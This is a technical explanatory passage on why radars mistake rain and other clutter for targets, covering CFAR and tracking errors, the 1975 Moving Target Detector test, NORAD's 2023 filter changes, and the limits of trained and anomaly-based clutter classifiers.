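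Rain is different because its detections are correlated. The drops rearrange in hundredths of a second, so the flicker in their combined echo is independent from one scan to the next. But the average echo from a shower's core can stay strong for minutes. By the rule of thumb for rainfall, a core with rain falling at about 9 millimetres an hour returns an echo about 30 times stronger than surrounding light rain at 1 millimetre an hour. If the core is small enough to stay out of the reference cells, its echo exceeds the threshold on about half of all scans.

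Suppose that one cell in 500 contains such a core, that each core exceeds the threshold half the time, and that the other cells never give a detection. The average detection rate is one in a thousand, as in the noise example, so an engineer who measured only the average false-alarm rate would find no difference between the two cases. But each core also passes the three-in-five test half the time, so one cell in a thousand starts a false track, 100,000 times as many as with noise.

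The core also moves. To allow for movement, the tracker searches for the next detection within an area, or gate, around the last one. Until the tracker has estimated the target's speed, the gate must be large enough for the fastest target of interest. An aircraft flying at 300 metres a second travels 1.5 kilometres during a five-second scan, so the first gate could cover about 36 of the resolution cells described in the previous section for a range of 50 kilometres. A shower drifting at 10 metres a second moves only 50 metres in that time and stays well inside the gate. The resulting track can be smooth and steady, with a plausible speed for a small drone.

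A gate that covers several rain cores can produce a faster track. If the tracker matches a detection from one core with a detection from another core 500 metres away on the next scan, five seconds later, the apparent speed is 100 metres a second, or 360 kilometres an hour, although nothing in the area is moving that fast. These tracks usually turn erratically or die out because the next detection rarely falls on the predicted line. In a large storm, however, there may be so many detections that one often falls on it.

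Most trackers also "coast" through missed detections by extending the path at its last known velocity. This keeps an aircraft on the screen when its echo fades, but it also prolongs false tracks. An operator may then see a continuous line made up partly of positions where the radar detected nothing.

### Doppler filters and clutter maps

A designer can reduce these errors by separating clutter from targets before applying the threshold. Moving target indication cancels stationary echoes but does not remove rain. A Doppler filter bank sorts echoes into bands of radial speed, and the software sets a separate threshold for each band.

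If the rain echoes in the storm example occupy two of eight speed bands and the target is in another, the radar has to distinguish the target mainly from receiver noise. The chance of detection rises from 0.2 per cent to at least the 36 per cent it would be in clear air. If the target and the rain share a band, the filter bank helps very little. Changing the pulse rate can still separate the rain from a fast missile with an ambiguous speed reading, but not from a drone that is actually approaching at the rain's speed.

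Stationary echoes need another method, because an aircraft flying across the beam falls into the same zero-speed band as the ground. A clutter map stores the usual strength of the ground echo in every cell and updates it gradually over many scans. The software reports a detection in that band only if the new echo is clearly stronger than the stored one. Each cell serves as its own reference, which avoids the problem of mixed reference cells. However, anything that stays in one place for long enough, such as a hovering drone, gradually becomes part of the map. A map that adapts slowly also does little to suppress rain, which moves on before the stored values have adjusted.

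### A side-by-side test of two processors

In the 1970s, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory combined these methods in a processor called the Moving Target Detector (MTD). It processed pulses in groups of ten and divided the echo from each of 360,000 range and direction cells into eight speed bands, for a total of about 2.9 million bands, each with its own adaptive threshold on every scan. A clutter map handled the zero-speed band.

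In *Comparison of the Performance of the Moving Target Detector*, O'Donnell and Cartledge (1977) tested the detector against the RVD-4, a modern processor of the time that did not use phase. For each small sector, the RVD-4 chose between ordinary video and video from which the radar had cancelled stationary echoes. It then turned the echo of each pulse into a one or a zero and counted the ones over a sliding window of pulses. Rain causes false alarms with this kind of count, as it does with the three-in-five rule, because its echo changes little in the thousandth of a second between pulses, so one strong echo is likely to be followed by several more. The RVD-4 measured this correlation and adjusted the required count to keep false alarms down.

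The tests ran near Atlantic City, New Jersey, in the summer of 1975. The processors needed different pulse rates, so each had its own radar, but the radars shared one antenna and observed the same aircraft at the same time. The engineers adjusted the radars to equal sensitivity and sent both sets of reports through the same tracking software. In clear air the two systems detected aircraft equally well. The main target was a Piper Cherokee, a small propeller aeroplane with a head-on radar cross-section of about 1 square metre.

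| Measurement | MTD | RVD-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a detection, flight in and out of heavy rain | 98% | 66% |
| Scans with a detection, flight over ground clutter | 99% | 82% |
| Clutter-to-target ratio at which detection falls to 50% | 42 dB | 22 dB |
| Average error in direction, clear air | 0.14° | 0.22° |

The third row means that the MTD could detect a target half the time when the ground echo on top of it was about 16,000 times stronger than the target's own echo, compared with about 160 times for the RVD-4. In the heaviest rain, whose echo was 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than receiver noise, the RVD-4 detected the aircraft on fewer than half the scans. Its misses fell on consecutive scans, so the tracker often lost the aircraft.

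The MTD also produced far fewer false tracks. O'Donnell and Cartledge report fewer than 100 false detections per scan whatever the weather, few enough for the tracker to remove almost all of them. Their plots show many false detections and tracks from the RVD-4 in the same rain. More accurate positions helped too, because they let the tracker use smaller gates, which admit fewer accidental matches.

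They concluded that the MTD had entirely eliminated the problem of false alarms in weather. That is a strong claim for a test that relied largely on one rainy day in August and was run by the laboratory that built the MTD. The two radars used slightly different frequencies, which leaves a little doubt about the exact figures, and the RVD-4 missed some targets over ground clutter because the aircraft was flying across the beam. Still, the difference in heavy rain is too large for these details to explain. The test supports using Doppler against rain when the target is an aeroplane, but it did not include drones or balloons, which can move at the same speed as the weather.

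### Detectors that use knowledge of the weather

A more recent approach gives the detector information about what fills each cell. A knowledge-based CFAR detector might use a map of coastlines to select reference cells only from the sea, or use a weather radar's measurements to determine whether the tested cell contains rain.

*Enhanced Radar Detection Based on a Weather-Aware Constant False Alarm Rate Algorithm* (Mapes, 2025) describes a detector of the second kind, developed at the University of Oklahoma. Ordinary CFAR tests only for a jump in power, which rain can also cause. Mapes's method adds measurements that a weather radar already calculates. A decision tree first determines whether a cell lies in clear air or in weather, and the detector then combines evidence from the measurements.

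She tested it on data from Horus, an experimental university radar that had recorded several aircraft in light precipitation, and added simulated targets to the recordings. The new method gave fewer false alarms and more detections than ordinary CFAR. Like the older methods, it had difficulty when a target moved at a radial speed similar to the rain's or lay along the edge of an area of clutter. Light precipitation is a much easier test than the storm over Atlantic City.

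Other research aims to estimate the clutter more accurately. A radar that combines many pulses or antenna elements can cancel much of the clutter if its software has a covariance matrix, a table of how the clutter varies from one measurement to another. The software has to estimate this matrix from limited data, much as CFAR estimates the background from 16 cells. DAFT3's *Combination of Old and New Methods Improves Radar Operation*, an article from the US Air Force's technology-transfer office, describes a patented way to estimate the matrix.

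According to the article, the older estimates were dependable but imprecise. Newer ones could be better, but were sometimes so unstable that extra data made the decisions worse. The inventor, Benjamin Robinson, combined the two for the first search for targets, when finding an object matters more than locating it exactly. DAFT3 predicts fewer false alarms, less operator fatigue and fewer wasted interceptor missiles, but gives no test figures.

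### What speed filters remove

Operators can avoid many false tracks by setting the software to ignore everything slow or small. This removes most rain and birds, but also any target that is equally slow or small. In 2015, for example, a small, slow gyrocopter flew to the US Capitol.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which monitors the continent's airspace for the US and Canada, had long concentrated on fast aircraft and missiles. *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025) recounts that a US command alerted NORAD to a Chinese surveillance balloon north of the Aleutian Islands on 27 January 2023. The balloon crossed Alaska, western Canada and the United States before a US fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. US fighters then shot down three more objects, over Alaska on 10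 February, the Yukon on 11 February and Lake Huron on 12 February.

General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, explained the change of filters to reporters that evening in the Department of Defense's *Off-Camera, On-The-Record Briefing* (2023). He said that radars remove slow clutter using limits he called "velocity gates", and that NORAD had adjusted some of them to show smaller objects more clearly. The latest objects were very small, reflected little radar energy and moved at about the speed of the wind. Rain also moves at about that speed, so a minimum speed low enough to admit a drifting balloon will also admit rain.

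In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee on 17 February, published on openparliament.ca, NORAD's deputy commander, Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, confirmed that NORAD had changed the filter after analysing its data on the Chinese balloon. The new setting admitted objects with lower speeds and smaller radar cross-sections. Pelletier acknowledged that this risked more false contacts, from birds or possibly even windblown dust, and said that the change had "probably" made the later detections possible.

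President Biden gave a similar account the day before. He said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky, and that the authorities were seeing more of them partly because of the changes to the radars (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response*, 2023). The officials agreed that the filter changes had increased detections but did not say by how much. VanHerck also said that people were watching more closely, which would have increased reports even with the old settings.

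Biden added that the three later objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. If so, the radars had correctly detected real objects, and the mistake was treating them as possible threats. Nobody could check this at the time by examining the Lake Huron object. The US Coast Guard had already stopped searching for it when Pelletier appeared before the committee, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence's *Evidence* (2023).

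That last object had first looked like a false alarm. On the afternoon of 11 February, NORAD detected a radar contact about 70 miles north of the US border and sent F-15s to investigate as the contact entered Montana. They arrived shortly before dark, without the data link that would have given them the ground radar data, and found nothing. The ground operators then lost the contact too, and civilian air traffic control had never tracked it. NORAD announced that the fighters had found no object matching the radar hits, as Global News reported, and called the contact an anomaly.

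Several hours later, an intermittent contact appeared farther east, heading for Wisconsin. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but had not confirmed this. A fighter shot it down the next day. He also said that for years NORAD had sent fighters after tracks that they could not match to anything. It had attributed some of these tracks to birds and some to weather, and had never explained the rest.

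## How do trained classifiers tell targets from clutter, and where do they fail?

A trained classifier applies rules learned from examples to several measurements of an echo, whereas a speed filter uses only one. The classifier may therefore be able to keep a slow aircraft and reject a shower drifting at the same speed. What it can learn depends on which stage of radar processing its data comes from.

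Some classifiers sort plots or tracks by measurements such as size, shape, speed and course. Others use data from earlier in the processing, either an image of the echoes or a Doppler spectrum, which shows how much energy an echo has at each radial speed. Anomaly detectors learn only what target-free clutter looks like and flag anything that differs.

### The shape of a cluster

Air traffic controllers want radars that detect aircraft farther away without also reporting more birds and insects. *Plot based target classification for ATC radars* (Neumann and Senkowski, 2015) therefore proposes assessing whether each radar plot comes from a wanted or an unwanted object. A patent by the US defence company Raytheon, *Weather and airborne clutter suppression using a cluster shape classifier*, describes one way to do this, developed with US Army funding. The method is meant to help where Doppler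 filtering falls short, since Doppler filtering cannot always separate a slow helicopter from fast-moving weather.

After the usual Doppler filter and CFAR threshold, Raytheon's software measures five features of each cluster of detections before reducing it to a plot.

| Feature | What the software calculates | How aircraft and weather differ |
|---|---|---|
| Range span | Distance between the nearest and farthest cells | Two to three times shorter for aircraft |
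| Range symmetry | Spread of the echo in range | Matches the transmitted pulse for a single point; wider for rain |
| Angle symmetry | Spread of the echo across the beam | Follows the shape of the beam for a single point |
| Range-angle skew | How far the cluster slants | Zero if its centreline lies at right angles to the beam |
| Area-perimeter ratio | Number of cells divided by number of edge cells | Usually lower for weather, which has ragged edges |

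Range symmetry is a variance. If cell i has range Rᵢ, and Aᵢ is the logarithm of its echo strength, the formula is

ΣAᵢRᵢ² / ΣAᵢ − R̄²

where R̄ is the average range, weighted in the same way. Suppose an aircraft fills three successive range cells with values of 1, 2 and 1. The variance is 0.5. A patch of rain that fills seven cells equally has a variance of 4. For the last feature, an edge cell is one with a neighbour missing on any of its four sides. A solid block of 25 cells has 16 edge cells and a ratio of 1.56, while a ragged cluster of 25 cells with only three in its interior has a ratio of 1.14.

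To train the classifier, engineers set aside recordings of aircraft and of other airborne echoes. They divide each feature's values into bins and count how often each class falls into each bin. During operation, the software measures a new cluster, looks up the stored frequencies and converts them into two confidence factors, one for "aircraft" and one for "non-aircraft". If short spans in range were common among the training aircraft and rare among the other echoes, a short span raises the "aircraft" factor much more than the "non-aircraft" factor.

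The tracker adds up both factors scan by scan for each track. If the non-aircraft total is higher, it removes the track from the display. Otherwise it keeps the track, so a tie counts as an aircraft.

Like the three-in-five rule for starting tracks, this method works less well against a small, compact shower, because the classifier's confidence that the shower is an aircraft may rise slightly with every scan.

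The patent includes two radar displays from a storm. The first, with the classifier off, shows many tracks without a transponder reply in the area of the weather. The second, from a few minutes later with the classifier on, shows none of the suspected weather tracks. Raytheon built the classifier into two radars with different frequency bands, beam widths and range resolutions, and reports a significant improvement in both.

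These displays come from a working radar in real weather, but the patent gives no error rates. An aircraft flying through the storm without a transponder would have produced the same symbol as a false track, so the displays cannot show whether the classifier removed a real aircraft along with the rain. The storm may also have changed between the two displays.

### Learning from an airport operator

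Two studies at Italian airports used an expert operator to train software to tell aircraft from snow. The first, *Improvements of radar clutter classification in air traffic control environment* (Pierucci and Bocchi, 2007), used a set of plots that the operator had classified by hand from radar data recorded during snowfall.

Wrabel, Graef and Brosch (2021), of the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt, describe how the system processed its data in *A Survey of Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Target Surveillance With Radar Sensors*. A stored map first removed ground clutter near the airport, then a CFAR detector and a plot extractor produced the plots. The training set also included plots that were hard to tell from clutter but that the operator had identified as targets or suspects. Labelling these "target" gave the classifier more difficult examples.

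Pierucci and Bocchi tried two ways of describing each plot. One used moments of inertia, which measure how an echo spreads around its centre. The other used six features that an expert operator relies on when separating snow from aircraft by eye. The second study, *Detection of snow clutter in ATC ground radar signal* (Pierucci, Bocchi and colleagues, 2008), used the same plot from two consecutive scans, which gave 13 numbers, six from each scan plus the distance the plot had moved.

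Wrabel and colleagues report results for a Bayes classifier, which compares how probable the measurements are under each class, and for two small neural networks.

| Classifier and input | Snow correctly rejected | Targets correctly kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, one scan | 97.8% | 78.5% |
| Radial basis function network, one scan | 98.3% | 88.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron, one scan | 96.6% | 95.1% |
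| Bayes, two scans | 91.3% | 93.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron, two scans | 98.6% | 98.8% |

The survey does not make entirely clear which study produced the first three rows, but they fit the three classifiers and the overall rate of about 95 per cent that Pierucci and Bocchi reported. The Bayes classifier in the first row performed well on false alarms but discarded more than a fifth of the targets.

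The multilayer perceptron did better with two scans, probably because an aircraft moves much farther than snow between turns of the antenna. The tests used ten-fold cross-validation, in which a classifier is trained on nine tenths of the recorded plots and tested on the rest, repeating until every plot has been tested. The tests did not measure how the classifier would perform in daily use or in a different kind of snowstorm.

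The operator's judgement was also used as the correct answer, so a score of 98 per cent means the software agreed with the operator on 98 per cent of plots. It cannot show whether the operator was right, or whether the software would be better where the two disagreed.

### Doppler spectra and echo images

A classifier that works before plot extraction can use information that plots leave out. In a 1991 article in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, Haykin, Stehwien and colleagues tested a Bayes classifier and a neural network on air traffic radar echoes, mainly to identify birds and weather. They used a series of echoes from the same place to calculate features that describe the shape and variability of the Doppler spectrum.

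A flock's average Doppler shift depends on its direction of flight as well as its composition. Wrabel and colleagues explain that the group therefore removed the average shift before classification. This made echoes within each class more alike, but it also made ground clutter resemble aircraft. A hillside and an airliner can have similarly narrow spectra, and the average shift was the clearest difference between them.

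Other researchers have fed small blocks of neighbouring radar cells directly into a neural network. In marine radar work that Wrabel and colleagues describe, each block was a row, a column or a square. A square could show that a bright cell belongs to the edge of a larger echo, but a square seven cells wide would not include a storm ten cells away. *Artificial Neural Networks and Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Radar Target Detection*, a review of learned detectors, lists other inputs, including maps of range against Doppler and the round picture on a traditional radar screen.

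Research on radar images can make these classifiers seem more capable than they are. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reviews more than 600 papers, many of them on recognising other radars' signals, processing radar images and resisting jamming. Many of the images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from a moving antenna into a detailed picture. A network that recognises vehicles or ships in such pictures has far more detail to work with than an air-defence radar obtains from a distant aircraft, so its accuracy does not show how well a classifier would handle storms and drones.

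### When every answer is wrong

A classifier with only two possible answers has to give one of them to everything it receives. If the possible classes are aircraft and rain, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an aircraft after a measurement x as

P(aircraft | x) = P(x | aircraft)P(aircraft) / [P(x | aircraft)P(aircraft) + P(x | rain)P(rain)]

Suppose the radar detects a kind of hail that was absent from the software's training data. The hail's measurements are very unusual for both known classes, occurring in one aircraft cluster in 10,000 and one rain cluster in a million. If the software assumes that aircraft and rain are equally common, the formula gives a 99 per cent probability that the hail is an aircraft, because such measurements are 100 times more common in aircraft clusters than in rain clusters.

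Suppose one cluster in a hundred is hail, and hail produces these measurements a tenth of the time. Adding hail to the formula as a third class reduces the probability of an aircraft from 99 to about 5 per cent, even though the measurements are the same.

Many neural networks have the same limitation. Their last step commonly turns a raw score zₖ for each class into

e^(zₖ) / Σe^(zⱼ)

so that the results add up to one across the classes in the list. This leaves no probability for anything outside the list. Raytheon's classifier also has no "unknown" result, because it compares two totals and acts on the larger even if both are low.

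*Cognitive Radar Principles for Defence and Security Applications* (2019), an article in an IEEE magazine, reports that modern classifiers can distinguish about a dozen types of target if they have been trained well on those types. It warns that classifiers "may fail completely" if the target is of a new type, differs somewhat from the training examples or is partly hidden. The warning is about targets, but an unfamiliar storm poses the same problem.

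Designers can have the software give no answer when every class fits badly, or have it report an estimate of its own error. Wrabel and colleagues note that Bayesian methods have long provided such estimates, and that combining several neural networks can provide similar ones. Disagreement among the networks would be a useful warning. However, uncertainty between aircraft and rain does not measure the chance that the echo is neither, and networks trained on the same examples may all make the same mistake.

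### Why a score of 99 per cent may be too high

Even when an echo belongs to a known class, a classifier's score can overstate the chance that its label is right. Figures from an experiment by Wrabel and colleagues show this. Their seven hours of air-surveillance recordings contained 205,200 plots from aircraft and 3,841,357 from other sources, a ratio of about one to 19. They then randomly discarded most of the non-aircraft plots, leaving twice as many aircraft plots as non-aircraft plots.

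Five types of classifier labelled more than 90 per cent of plots correctly in this altered mixture. The best, a decision tree, exceeded 96 per cent, and its accuracy on the two classes differed by less than three percentage points. Balancing the data can help a classifier learn a rare class, but it also changes what share of the classifier's "aircraft" labels will be right.

If the decision tree were correct for exactly 96 per cent of each class, 98 per cent of the plots it labelled as aircraft in the altered mixture would be aircraft. In the original recordings, it would correctly label about 197,000 aircraft plots but also label about 154,000 others as aircraft, so its positive predictive value, the share of aircraft labels that are correct, would be only 56 per cent. The drop comes entirely from the larger number of non-aircraft plots.

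Individual scores change in the same way. The next table assumes that a score is accurate for the two-to-one mixture and converts it to the mixture in the original recordings. A score of 90 per cent means odds of nine to one in favour of an aircraft, which include the two-to-one advantage that aircraft had in training. Dividing by two removes that advantage and leaves 4.5 to one. Multiplying 4.5 by the ratio in the original recordings, 205,200 to 3,841,357, gives odds of about one to four.

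| Score in the altered mixture | Chance of an aircraft in the original recordings |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 73% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

Engineers can apply this correction if they know the real mixture, but the mixture changes with the weather. In a storm that produced ten times as many clutter plots, a score of 99 per cent would mean only a 21 per cent chance that the plot was a target. Real attacks are much rarer than ordinary aircraft, so an uncorrected threat score could be even more misleading.

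The same survey cites a track classifier by Ghadaki and colleagues that used flight path, radar cross-section and speed. It correctly classified 97.72 per cent of tracks recorded over 364 scans, but about half of those tracks were aircraft (557, against 542 others). For a radar whose tracks are mostly clutter, the share of aircraft labels that are correct would have to be calculated separately. Both experiments also identified aircraft by their transponders, so they measured how well the classifiers found aircraft that cooperate with air traffic control, and a missile or a drone that wasn't transmitting would have counted as non-aircraft.

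### Learning only what clutter looks like

An anomaly detector does not need examples of every target. In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) built one from a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to encode data and then reconstruct it.

Their system starts with I and Q samples from a series of pulses at one range and converts them into a Doppler profile. It keeps the phase, so each profile z is a list of complex numbers. The first network, the encoder, turns the profile into a probability distribution over possible codes. The second, the decoder, takes a code drawn from that distribution and produces a reconstruction ẑ. Training uses only clutter and receiver noise, and adjusts both networks to reduce

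‖z − ẑ‖² + βD

where the first term is the reconstruction error, D measures how far the distribution of codes strays from a standard one, and β sets the balance between the two.

After training, the networks' reconstruction error serves as the detection score. The networks should reconstruct familiar clutter fairly well and targets less well, because a target adds a pattern they have not learned. The team used separate clutter data to set the detection threshold at the score that 1 per cent of target-free profiles exceeded.

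The tests also included whitening, which estimates the strength and correlations of the clutter from neighbouring ranges and then evens them out. The comparison methods included matched filters, which measure how well the samples fit the pattern expected from a target at a particular speed. The adaptive versions also estimate the clutter from nearby data, and one, ANMF-Tyler, suits clutter with heavy tails.

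In simulations of heavy-tailed clutter mixed with receiver noise, the autoencoder detected targets about 2 to 3 decibels weaker than ANMF-Tyler could, with roughly half to two thirds of the power. The team then used two recordings of sea clutter from the South African coast, each covering 96 range cells 15 metres deep. They appear to have added simulated targets to them, since the paper describes the target echo by a formula and they varied its strength.

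In the sea recordings, the autoencoder beat ANMF-Tyler at most target radial speeds away from zero. Close to zero, where sea echoes are strongest, it performed worse without whitening, and Rouzoumka and colleagues describe it as "clearly miscalibrated" on one recording. The abstract's claim of better detection both with and without whitening is therefore too broad.

Combining the autoencoder with ANMF-Tyler after whitening gave the best results near zero speed. The combination converts each method's score into the probability that clutter alone would score at least as high, then takes a weighted average of the logarithms of those probabilities. It typically gained 1 to 2 decibels over ANMF-Tyler on one recording and 0.5 to 1 on the other. Rouzoumka and colleagues list continuous adjustment to a changing background as future work.

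Meena, Rouzoumka and colleagues (2026), in *Radar Detection through Rectified Flow Matching*, share several authors with that study but use a different kind of network. During training, they pair each clutter sample x₁ with a random sample x₀ from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and draw a straight line between them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁

The network learns the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀, at points along many such lines. When run forwards, it turns random numbers into artificial clutter. To test a new echo, the software runs the network backwards from that echo to get a list of numbers, z. If the echo contains only familiar clutter, z should look like a Gaussian sample. The detection score is ‖z‖², the sum of the squared numbers, and the software classifies an echo with a high score as a target.

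This study used only simulated data. For each type of clutter, it used 10,000 samples for training, 10,000 for setting the threshold and 5,000 for testing, again with a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent. With Gaussian clutter and noise, the method detected more targets than the adaptive filters and a kernel-based anomaly detector. With heavy-tailed clutter, an adaptive filter of the same type as ANMF-Tyler was better at detecting weak targets, but the new method matched or slightly outperformed it on stronger ones.

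It was also fast, taking 0.021 milliseconds per sample compared with 1.9 for the adaptive filter. Testing the 6.4 million cells of the Point Mugu example one at a time would still take more than two minutes, so a radar that completes a rotation every four seconds would need to test many at once. Meena and colleagues warn that their method assumes a target will increase the score, which may not be true in highly varied clutter.

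A false-alarm probability of 1 per cent is suitable for comparing methods but far too high for most automatic tracking. Over those 6.4 million cells, it would give 64,000 false alarms on every turn of the antenna. The highest rate that Thurber gave as typical for trackers is one in a million. Setting a threshold for that rate by the same method would take about 100 million independent clutter samples. About 100 of them would exceed the threshold, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 per cent. The 10,000 samples in the flow-matching study would probably include none above that threshold.

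### Unfamiliar weather as an anomaly

An anomaly detector scores each echo by how unusual it is compared with the detector's training data. A new kind of storm can be as unusual as a missile, so the score alone does not distinguish them. The two 2026 studies did not test this because they used no recordings of rain or snow.

A simplified version of the flow-matching detector shows how large the effect could be. Each simulated echo has 32 real numbers, so familiar clutter should score 32 on average, and 1 per cent of target-free echoes should exceed a threshold of about 53.5. If the clutter is Gaussian and its power doubles with no other change, the average score doubles to 64 and about 73 per cent of target-free echoes exceed that threshold. Under the usual rule relating rainfall to radar echoes, rain needs to become only about one and a half times as heavy to double its echo power.

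Whitening would correct much of this error when rain covers the neighbouring ranges evenly, because it would measure the extra power there and scale the echo down. At the edge of a storm it would underestimate the rain's power, as CFAR does, so the rain might still look like a target.

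## Would more training examples remove the errors?

More training examples would remove some of the errors. A classifier like Raytheon's uses its training set to estimate how often each class produces each measurement, and a small set gives poor estimates. If 2 per cent of all aircraft clusters belong in a particular bin, a training set of 100 aircraft should have about two there, but it could easily have none or four by chance. With 10,000 aircraft, the count would usually be between about 170 and 230. The typical percentage error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as many examples make it ten times smaller.

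A longer recording also covers more conditions. If hail falls at a site on one day in 200, and hail days occur independently, the chance of recording no hail is 86 per cent over a month but about 0.4 per cent over three years. This is the best argument for collecting more data, and it applies to the previous section's example of hail that looked like an aircraft.

### Overlapping classes

Once the estimates are accurate, errors remain wherever two classes produce the same measurements. Take a classifier that separates drones from rain with a single measurement. The two classes are equally common, and in each the measurement follows a bell curve of the same width. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, the best threshold lies halfway between them, and 15.9 per cent of each class falls on the wrong side. In general the minimum error is

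Φ(−d/2)

where d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. Moving the threshold either way would only raise the total.

A second measurement can lower the minimum error. If it is as good as the first and varies independently of it, adding the two doubles the gap between the averages but makes the standard deviation only 1.41 times as large. The distance d rises from 2 to 2.83, and the minimum error falls to 7.9 per cent.

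The table compares the two ways of improving this classifier, assuming that it is known which class has the higher average and that the software sets its threshold halfway between the two classes' averages in its training examples.

| Training examples per class | Average error, one measurement | Average error, two measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 16.0% | 8.0% |
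| Unlimited | 15.9% | 7.9% |

The software makes fewer errors with two measurements and one example of each class than with one measurement and unlimited examples. Real classifiers have much more to learn than the position of one threshold, so they need far more examples, but their errors level off in the same way. Engineers can check whether this has happened by training on larger and larger sets and plotting the error. A flat curve suggests that more examples of the same kind will not help, although it can also mean that the software is too simple for the data.

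To reduce the error much, the second measurement has to contain new information. If its random variations have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the first, the minimum error falls only to 14.6 per cent. A second reading of echo strength a thousandth of a second after the first would add little, because rain hardly changes in that time. An object's speed relative to the wind would probably add more.

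Some scenes are also much harder than others, however much data engineers collect. In *RASPNet*, Venkatasubramanian, Kang and colleagues (2024) simulated the ground echoes that an airborne radar would receive at 100 places in the United States. At five of them, they trained a neural network to locate a target. With 90,000 training examples for each place, the average error was 10 metres at the Bonneville Salt Flats in Utah and 220 metres at the Grand Canyon. A conventional method did worse at both, with errors of 22 and 1,004 metres. A better network might reduce the error at the canyon, so 220 metres is not a proven minimum.

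### Changing conditions

Training also relies on future echoes resembling the recorded ones. Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it receives in use. It can occur when the melting layer rises or falls with the seasons, birds migrate, wind roughens the sea, or a radar is used at a new site with different hills and coastlines. An adversary can also cause it deliberately by making targets resemble clutter or clutter resemble targets.

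In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect such a shift without labels for the new echoes. They used 71 recordings, each about 65 seconds long, from one radar at Yantai, on the Chinese coast. The recordings were made over less than three days in November 2022, in seas from smooth to rough. The targets were steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated target that the team added. They trained eight neural-network detectors, each on part of a single recording, and tested each one on the other 70.

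The simplest way to estimate a detector's error rate is from its average confidence. A detector that is 90 per cent confident on average should be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. When the detectors only had to choose between target and clutter, this estimate was off by an average of 32 percentage points, with recordings with low and high error rates weighted equally. It was usually too low where errors were common. An estimate can be 32 points too low only if the true error rate is at least 32 per cent, so some detectors must have remained confident while getting about a third or more of the echoes in a recording wrong.

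Zang and colleagues propose comparing the detector's answers with the mix of classes in its training data. For example, a detector might be trained on echoes of which 10 per cent were targets, then report targets in 40 per cent of new echoes with complete confidence. If targets still make up 10 per cent of the echoes, at least 30 per cent of its answers must be wrong, although an error estimate based on its average confidence would be zero.

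The full method extends this reasoning to uncertain answers. It pairs each answer with a label from the training mix so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, then uses the average mismatch to estimate the error rate. This reduced the average gap from 32 points to 3.8, and counting only mismatches above a threshold reduced it to 2.2. With four kinds of target as well as clutter, the two versions had gaps of 9.5 and 6.2 points, compared with 38 for average confidence.

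The method works only if the mix of classes stays roughly the same, and in air defence the mix changes most during an attack. If a real raid raised the share of targets from 10 to 40 per cent and the detector identified every one correctly, the method would give an error rate of 30 per cent. It can also miss errors that cancel out, because a detector that missed half the targets and labelled an equal number of clutter echoes as targets would leave the mix unchanged. Zang and colleagues acknowledge this second weakness and do not claim that their method can always find the true error rate.

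The study's results show that conditions at one site can change enough within three days to make a detector trained on a single recording fail. The study did not measure shifts between sites or seasons, or shifts caused by rain and birds. Each detector also learned from only about 26 seconds of data, so training on many different recordings would probably have prevented some of the failures. The study is therefore a good argument against collecting more data under the same conditions, but not against collecting data under more varied ones.

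### Wrong labels

Radar data is hard to label. Most people can see whether a photograph contains a bird, but a radar echo is harder to recognize. Even experts may be unable to label weak targets in strong clutter reliably, according to a second study by the same group, *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

Whether more data helps depends on the kind of mistake. Let p be the true chance that an echo with certain measurements is a target, and let the people labelling the data give a random fraction φ of all echoes the wrong label. The share of these echoes labelled "target" is then

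(1 − φ)p + φ(1 − p) = φ + (1 − 2φ)p

If φ is less than a half, this share is more than a half exactly when p is. Random mistakes therefore don't change the best decision, and a large enough training set can average them out.

More training examples do not remove systematic labelling errors. If people label 30 per cent of targets as clutter but never label clutter as a target, then among echoes with a probability p of being a target, the share labelled "target" is 0.7p, which exceeds a half only when p is above 71 per cent. A classifier trained on these labels would label as clutter an echo that had a 60 per cent chance of being a target. More examples labelled in the same way would make it do so more consistently. The transponder-based labels in the previous section can cause this kind of error.

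Even random mistakes do harm in practice, because a neural network can memorise individual wrong labels. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually −log q, where q is the probability the network gives the supplied label. If the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.001, the penalty is 6.9, ten times what it would be at 0.5. Training therefore adjusts the network heavily to fit that one label. Zang and colleagues instead use a penalty of 1 − q, which can never exceed 1 and is only about twice as large at a probability of 0.001 as at 0.5.

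They tested this on sea recordings from Yantai, training the detectors with some labels deliberately changed and then testing them on correctly labelled data. At a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000, detection with ordinary penalties fell markedly as the number of wrong labels rose. With the new penalty, detection stayed higher and steadier until about half the labels were wrong, which for two classes is no better than labelling at random. The new penalty also did better than two existing methods for handling wrong labels, although it was less robust in rougher seas.

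The method can tolerate more random labelling mistakes when there are more classes. For K classes, the theoretical limit on the share of wrong labels is (K − 1)/K. With five classes this is 80 per cent, because the wrong labels are spread over four classes and the right one remains the most common below that limit. Tests on radar recordings of six types of drone followed the same trend.

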